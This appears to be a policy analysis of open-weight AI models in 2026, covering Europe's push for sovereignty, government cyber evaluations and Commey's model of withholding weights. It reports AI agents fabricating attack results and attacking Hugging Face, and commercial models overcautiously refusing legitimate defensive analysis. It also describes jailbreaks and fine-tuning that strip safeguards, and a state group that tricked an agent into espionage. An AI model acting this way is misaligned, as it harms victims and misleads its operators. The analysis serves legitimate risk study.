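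The Council, which advises the French government, wants Europe to build its own frontier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some experts wanted huge joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have kept the models available in June.

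By the autumn, the Commission seemed to be moving away from Mensch's position. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, also considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic. The head of the German translation company DeepL sided with Mensch. If Europe concentrates on using AI, it will need good models from elsewhere, and the free ones will often be Chinese.

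### Chinese models on European servers

Several large European companies were already using Chinese models when Washington issued its order. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange said at the Paris fair that they combined American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Siemens named DeepSeek and Qwen, along with Nvidia's Nemotron. The withdrawal may have encouraged more companies to combine models this way, but these examples don't show a sudden turn to China.

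European authorities have mainly objected to Chinese services that collect users' data. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and the Czech government banned the company's products from public administration that July because of concerns that the Chinese state could access data. Companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers avoid sending their data to DeepSeek, but the model may still have hidden behaviour from its training.

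The Commission has proposed changing the EU's cybersecurity law to limit the role of high-risk suppliers in critical infrastructure. If officials applied such limits to Chinese weights, Europe would lose its strongest open-weight fallback. Mistral would gain customers, even if its model were weaker or more expensive to run.

### A weapon or a fallback?

Some evidence suggests that Europe wants to take business from American firms. The Commission complains that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly American and proprietary, and it plans to promote European open source in partner countries. The French Council argues that warnings of catastrophic risk help a few companies justify their control over AI and the revenue it brings. If Europe acted on these views, American companies would lose sales.

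When an order cut American AI companies off from foreign customers, the Commission and Austria tried to regain access, though a government that wanted to weaken those companies would have had reason to welcome the order. The Commission plans to judge its open-source policy partly by how many of the EU's own digital funding calls include open source or open models, according to its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026). This measures support for open technology in Europe rather than losses in America. The Commission's most specific target for users concerns office tools, messaging and email, where Microsoft has more to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

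The EU's policy is therefore better explained as an effort to secure a fallback, though having one can also push American prices down. Mistral's motives are more commercial, since it publishes some models' weights to win customers and keeps other models to sell. The evidence that the EU is using openness against American companies would be stronger if it paid Mistral to publish a model the company would rather sell, or subsidised free models for customers outside Europe.

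### Imported chips and expensive electricity

Europe would still depend on the United States for chips and cloud computing even if Mistral published a model as good as Anthropic's. The EU makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies on America and East Asia for AI chips. The Commission proposes a European factory for advanced chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Until then the gigafactories will mostly have to use imported chips. European companies hold only 15% of the EU's cloud market, while three American companies hold more than 70%, so many users of Mistral's weights will probably run them on American companies' servers.

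Electricity for energy-intensive industry costs roughly twice as much in the EU as in the United States. If the prices were $160 and $80 per megawatt-hour, a data centre using one gigawatt all year would pay about $700 million more in the EU. If the data centre cost $40 billion to build and equip and lasted five years, the difference would add about 8% to its yearly cost. This is a handicap for a company selling AI services at low prices, but a government could afford it for a fallback.

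Keeping up with the frontier is much harder to afford. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so within two years Europe would need to spend at least four times as much to keep its place. They think smaller countries can realistically run models under their own control, but not train new ones at the leaders' pace.

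## Does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Open-weight releases do spread dangerous capabilities, at least in hacking. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the best open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by four to seven months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. How much harm a release adds depends on who would have gained the same ability anyway, and on whether attackers or defenders make better use of it.

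### Four to seven months behind

AISI estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short hacking tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest needed ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In earlier internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

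AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

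*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model on par with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The figures in the table come from CAISI (2026), except the closed models' overall score, which comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

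| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best models |

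GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, had scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on other open models but still far behind the frontier. Its one complete attack suggests that it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network once someone has given it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because The Last Ones has no defenders watching for intruders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

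The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore overstates the closed models' advantage for a criminal with an ordinary account, because the stronger closed model may refuse to help when the weaker open one would not.

### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models improved quickly after July. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, uses a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could complete any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to do so in Irregular's tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese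 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. But Irregular and the two government institutes also found open models that would attempt attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

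When the makers of an open-source program fix a security flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw and exploit it. Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power. Software makers will have to deliver updates faster, because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3.

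In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, the model whose release to foreigners the US government had stopped in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One extra success in ten could easily be luck, so the result supports a tie rather than a Chinese lead. K3.1 Pro never refused, although Moonshot had said it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data.

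Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot's weights were available by 5 November, so a capability that Washington considered too dangerous for foreigners was free to download after about five months. That is consistent with AISI's July estimate, and AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open models has "broadly held". The danger can increase even if that gap stays the same. Closed models made an unusually large advance in hacking in spring 2026, and open models have now matched much of it.

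Frontier models have meanwhile become more capable. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. If the gap between open models and the frontier holds, an open model will do the same in the first half of 2027.

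Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap using a different measure, an index that combines many tests. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was at the upper end of AISI's range in October. Defenders can reasonably plan for the first open model with a new hacking ability to arrive about six months after the first closed one, give or take a month or two.

### Biology

There is less evidence on biological weapons, partly because nobody can safely test a model on the whole process of making one. Testers use questions, laboratory plans and troubleshooting problems instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts on all three. It also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the lag in biology is similar, open models already have this expertise or soon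 will.

The safety organisation SaferAI tested the open model GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which involved knowledge with both medical and harmful uses.

Even with a model that answers biology questions well, a user needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill to make a weapon, and the model can supply only part of that skill. But the case for openness is weaker in biology than in hacking. A software company that finds a flaw can send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. A model release that helps attackers and defenders equally will therefore protect defenders less in biology.

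### Misuse by criminals and armies

The best-documented case of AI-run espionage involved a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations by falsely telling it that it was testing defences. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on closed models, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

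These cases show that attackers don't need open weights, but not that they prefer closed models. Anthropic could discover the campaign because the requests went through its computers. If the group had run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, the victims might have noticed an intrusion, but no developer would have seen the requests. Misuse of open models is therefore probably under-reported, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

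Evidence of military use is also limited. There are allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models in breach of the licence. More broadly, *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models for coding and for agents that carry out tasks, and calls their systems "a serious and growing threat" to US national security. Publishing the models' weights probably matters little to the Chinese army, since Beijing can require Chinese companies to hand them over privately. It matters more to the army of a country without its own AI industry, which can choose among several strong models without asking any supplier.

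So far, AI-run attacks have mostly used familiar weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski point to outdated software, default passwords and exposed services, and conclude that AI has mainly increased how often attackers exploit them. An organisation that fixes these basic problems is protected from much of what open models could do in 2026. Results on AISI's newer ranges suggest this protection is weakening.

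### Commey's model of withholding

A developer that withholds a model delays only people who can't get a substitute. Commey's 2026 mathematical model of this effect distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who protect software, often lack these options. Opportunists would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

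Each group has an acquisition rate, λ (lambda), which is its chance per year of finding a substitute while the developer withholds the model. Commey assumes this rate stays constant, so a group waits 1/λ years on average. In his baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

The model also counts earlier access as more important than later access. The discount rate, ρ (rho), sets how quickly the importance falls. At Commey's rate of 0.35, a moment of access one year from now counts about 70% as much as a moment of access today. A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it forever has a total discounted access of e<sup>−ρT</sup>/ρ. Averaging over all the times at which the group might succeed gives

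A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

For adversaries, A is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders, it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. For a group with access from the first day, it would be 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore lowers A by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so it delays the defenders it was supposed to protect more than it delays the adversaries.

Commey also asks what each group gains if the developer publishes the model. Publication gives a group something new only if the group still has no substitute, which has probability e<sup>−λt</sup> after t years of withholding. The table shows the result after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone.

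| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

Publishing the model helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, which is the strongest argument for publishing. But it helps opportunists most, because withholding the model had kept it from nearly all of them.

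These results depend on how fast each side finds substitutes, and nobody has measured those rates. If the rate were 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, publication would add 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. The published model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from the release because they get five times as much use from the model.

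The rates also depend on what followers do. When Moonshot publishes a model as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5 no longer delays anyone who can run Moonshot's model, including opportunists, who had almost no other way to get one as good. Still, as Commey stresses, the gap of four to seven months is not an acquisition rate, because a group also needs hardware and skill to use what it downloads.

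### Why the model doesn't settle the policy

The numbers in the table measure how much capability each group gains, but policymakers also have to weigh what each group does with it. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands, and a tenth as much harm in opportunists' hands. Publication then adds 0.50 of protection and 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49 of harm, which is almost a tie. If opportunists do a fifth as much harm instead, the total harm rises to 0.59 and publication does more harm than good. Nobody knows how much harm opportunists would do with each unit of capability, and a small difference in that number can change whether publication is worthwhile.

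A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later but can't take back a published one, which is a further reason against publishing. Commey adds a one-time penalty for this irreversibility to the two policies that publish the weights immediately. He also includes benefits of publishing, such as privacy, competition and local control, and allows for the possibility that a closed provider is hacked or comes under political pressure.

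Commey then compares four policies. The first column of figures gives each policy's overall value in the baseline, where a higher (less negative) number is better. The second shows how often each policy came out best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Value in the baseline | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31.3% of combinations |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
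| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he allowed a wider range of values, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as publication with safeguards, but with a narrower range the figure was only 7.7%. The amount of opportunistic misuse also made a large difference, with controlled access best in 2.5% of combinations when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

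In Commey's model, safeguards that users can remove still deter some misuse. Sophisticated adversaries always remove them, but some opportunists don't know how or don't bother. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less useful to defenders. Easily removed safeguards like GLM-5.3's would presumably deter much less.

The best policy in the baseline gives selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years. A leader could hardly give them that long in 2026, because a follower would probably publish a comparable model within about half a year. Followers can also give defenders a head start, but theirs have been short. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

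Commey's model also gives the chance that such a head start works, meaning that a selected defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey assumes that μ is 2.5, so that defenders need about five months on average. A head start of 1.72 years then works 72% of the time, and one of two weeks works only 9% of the time. Z.ai's partners may have been faster than Commey's average defender, but two weeks is very little time to find flaws, correct them and get the corrections to users.

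### Hugging Face's defenders

The incident at Hugging Face is the clearest example of an open model helping defenders when closed ones would not. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. They blamed the refusals on safeguards that mistook defensive work for an attack, but did not name the companies whose models had refused.

Commey's model attributes this kind of benefit to publication. The defenders had a legitimate need, no time to negotiate with a provider, and evidence they did not want to send to another company. Z.ai used the episode to present itself as a friend of defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company promised an "open shield" to go with GLM-5.3 and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. In the same announcement, the company acknowledged that it could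 not control how people used the published weights.

It is less clear that defenders need weights that everyone can download. Commey suggests that providers could instead offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked, or give them a private copy of a model in advance. Either would have helped Hugging Face without helping criminals. But providers would have to decide who qualifies, and they may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software. A government could also cut off foreign defenders' access, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

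Selected defenders can find many software flaws with closed models, without public weights. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found overstates the protection.

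### Hardware as a barrier

Moonshot recommends 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most criminals and most small defenders cannot run it. The Zhipu engineer who considered open weights a small risk to China relied on this point.

Running an open model that is good at hacking takes less hardware than the size of Kimi K3 suggests. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, yet in October Barry ranked it above every other open model in hacking. At one byte each, its weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight AI chips. A company or a well-organised criminal group can afford to buy or rent one. China's draft export controls would restrict a model for its size alone at 2 trillion weights, far more than GLM-5.3 has.

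Developers also make smaller models from larger ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI's smaller open model from 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. A small model usually loses some of the original's ability, and it may lose more on long attacks than on single tasks, because one serious mistake makes a long attack fail. But small models are improving, so hardware requirements delay the spread of a capability more than they prevent it.

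Renting also gets around the barrier, because a person can pay a hosting company for each request to an open model without owning a chip. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on that test. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack on one of the newer ranges. These prices leave out the work of choosing a target and getting into its network, but they suggest that computing costs alone won't deter many attackers.

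Renting brings back some control because a hosting company can monitor requests and refuse customers, as the developer of a closed model can, and must obey the law of the country where it operates. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosts and companies that rent out AI chips are plausible chokepoints. Controls on them would mainly affect opportunists, since a state agency can use its own machines.

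A lack of hardware can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Commey tested what happens if some groups need time to put published weights to use. In his baseline, publishing immediately with safeguards beat giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. A small hospital without AI chips or engineers will probably be slower than a criminal group that specialises in hacking.

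### How much do followers add?

If Chinese companies stopped publishing, open models would still spread dangerous capabilities, though more slowly. In Raschka's comparison of general ability, Amazon's Ergo was about twelve weeks further behind closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If Ergo had been the best model available to download, the public would have waited that much longer for the same ability. The delay could be longer for hacking, because American developers might be more careful about publishing models with such skills. It could also be longer if Amazon published Ergo partly in response to Chinese competition.

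Under Commey's assumptions, a twelve-week delay would raise the share of selected defenders with protection in place from about 65% to 80%. This assumes that they start when the closed model appears and that K3.1 Pro's weights arrive five months later.

The other followers add much less. Models from the Gulf states, Russia and Europe trail the best Chinese ones, so an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro gains little from Falcon, GigaChat or Mistral's models. Training courses and regional centres don't offer anything an attacker could download. Almost all the proliferation that followers cause therefore comes from a few Chinese companies, mainly those that publish their best models within weeks of finishing them.

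## Does sharing weaken or spread safety norms?

The leading American developers test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and sometimes delay a release. They do most of this under their own policies, which they can change if competitors publish strong models without the same precautions. Open releases clearly weaken safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. There is much less evidence that open releases have made American companies lower their standards. In the months after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the largest American developers asked for stricter limits, although fear of China still made them unwilling to stop.

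### Safeguards on a downloaded model

A little further training can remove a model's safeguards, even by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by training it on seemingly harmless material, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A bank that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore make it less safe.

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has less reason to spend money training the model to refuse requests, because users can remove the refusals. It can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model's hacking results suggest that the omission achieved little.

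This effect follows from how weights work, and tests of several models confirm it. It doesn't show that a company with a closed model has become less careful.

### Clauses about competitors

No common standard exists for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The second company then loses out by being cautious, while the public gets the capability anyway.

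OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

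Both clauses could apply to an open-weight release such as K3.1 Pro, but they also cover a careless closed competitor. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards is not evidence that the company has relaxed them.

The clearest case of a relaxed commitment came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, so it would have faced much of this pressure even without Chinese models.

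American companies have also neglected safety norms without a Chinese example to follow. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

The leading companies moved towards caution after K3. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026, less than seven weeks after Moonshot published the weights. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that open competitors make leaders less cautious. But other events that summer had alarmed the companies, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and they might have gone further without competition from China.

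### How a delay uses up a lead

A leader that slows down while its followers continue will lose some of its lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms, and that they should not squander their advantage in computing power. On this view, a lead gives a company time to spend on safety.

Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) describes two delays that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares these delays with the average lag of open models, which Epoch AI measured at four months, taken here as 120 days.

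| Delay | Length | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve the next | 14 days | 12% |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | At least 42 days | At least 35% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 50% to 75% |

These shares are calculated as if the leader made no progress during the delay and followers continued at full speed. In practice, the leader can work on other things, and followers that distil its models have to wait longer for something new to copy. The leader may also have stronger models that it hasn't released. But a legal wait would apply to each new model, so even a small loss could add up.

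A closed Chinese model would threaten the lead as much as an open one, as Anthropic argues in its July 2026 position on open weights. Amodei writes there that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. Publishing a model makes the problem worse mainly by letting other developers build on it, so a slowdown would have to include more developers.

Competition among American companies also makes it hard to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among American developers that progress might soon have to slow. Each developer would prefer that all slow down, but fears losing its position if it goes first. Nobody has measured how much of that fear is about Moonshot or DeepSeek and how much is about other American companies.

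### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories feared that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

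The letter mentions neither China nor open weights. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory situation that summer. But the letter's request for "frontier-wide" tools has consequences for Chinese developers. In December, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. If American companies stopped for three months and Moonshot continued, Moonshot could reach the frontier by the end.

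Some signatories acknowledged that China would have to take part. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the process could begin with only the United States and China, and that other countries would follow. His colleague Jason Wolfe called for international coordination that each side could verify.

Verifying a pause is harder once a model is public. Inspectors could visit Moonshot's data centres and check whether it was training a larger model, but they couldn't visit everyone who had downloaded its previous one. If that earlier model were good enough to do AI research by itself, people with enough rented chips could keep improving it during a pause. The letter doesn't propose a solution, though OpenAI said in its endorsement that it wanted to work on pacing tools with "the open-source community" as well as other laboratories.

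### Amodei's plan and foreign weights

Amodei had written about foreign open weights the day before the letter. Microsoft had organised a statement supporting open-weight models, which more than 200 companies signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. In his reply, Amodei denied that he had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals.

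He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thought some cooperation was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. Under such a rule, a Chinese company would have to test a model before publishing it, and presumably withhold the weights if the model failed.

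In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, those in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

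*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the follow-up essay published in November, turned these ideas into principles for legislation. It still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that a government agency could stop a company from training a model that was too capable for its safeguards. An American agency could stop Anthropic in this way, but not Moonshot.

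Amodei's answer for China is mainly to limit its supply of chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Restricting chips could preserve the American lead, but the plan also depends on Beijing's help with testing, which Beijing may be reluctant to give to a country that is trying to keep Chinese companies short of chips.

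### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who still advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". This means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through rules that large companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. The report summarises a column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which describes leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day.

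In July, Sacks had connected this suspicion to foreign open-weight models. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that treating Chinese models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5. In his view, such a model was no longer Chinese once Americans had downloaded it and run it on their own computers.

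In September, Trump's former AI czar told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products, rather than through official approval of models. Liability works poorly for foreign models whose weights are free to download. A hospital attacked with GLM-5.3 would have to find the attacker, or sue Z.ai in China and persuade a court that the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with its model.

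Sacks is right that testing rules could favour large companies. The tests would cost a small developer more relative to its revenue, and any developer that publishes weights would find it harder to prove that its safeguards last. The July proposal reduces this problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But Moonshot is also a young company, and its models are capable enough to need testing. If Moonshot refused, the rule would achieve little unless Washington kept its models out of the American market, and excluding them would help Anthropic.

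Anthropic's own delays are some evidence that it is sincere, though 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may have expected the delays to cost little or the proposed law to help Anthropic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence for either.

Critics of the industry also distrust Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That concern tends to favour stronger public control rather than the lighter rules Sacks wants.

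### What outsiders can do with published weights

Openness can also help safety. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the industry statement's argument that a broad community can examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

Open models are clearly easier to examine. A university can test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, repeat the test on exactly the same model years later and study what happens inside it. With a closed model, researchers usually see only the answers, and the company can change the model or cancel their access. Government institutes can test closed models with the safeguards off, but only by arrangement with the developer.

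Safeguards are harder to fix in open models than in closed ones. If a researcher finds a way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic can change the service for every customer. Z.ai can respond to the same problem in GLM-5.3 by publishing a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Amodei disputes the industry's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

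Some of the leaders' practices have spread to followers. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The Emirati company G42 has published a frontier safety framework.

Followers also gain influence over standards when their models are good enough to matter. In 2023, a safety agreement among American companies would have covered nearly all the strongest models. By late 2026, such an agreement would have left out the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, which is why Amodei wants China to take part in testing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public in a declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign. But Özcan and colleagues criticise the declaration for ignoring the particular problems of advanced models, so a wider group does not necessarily produce a better standard.

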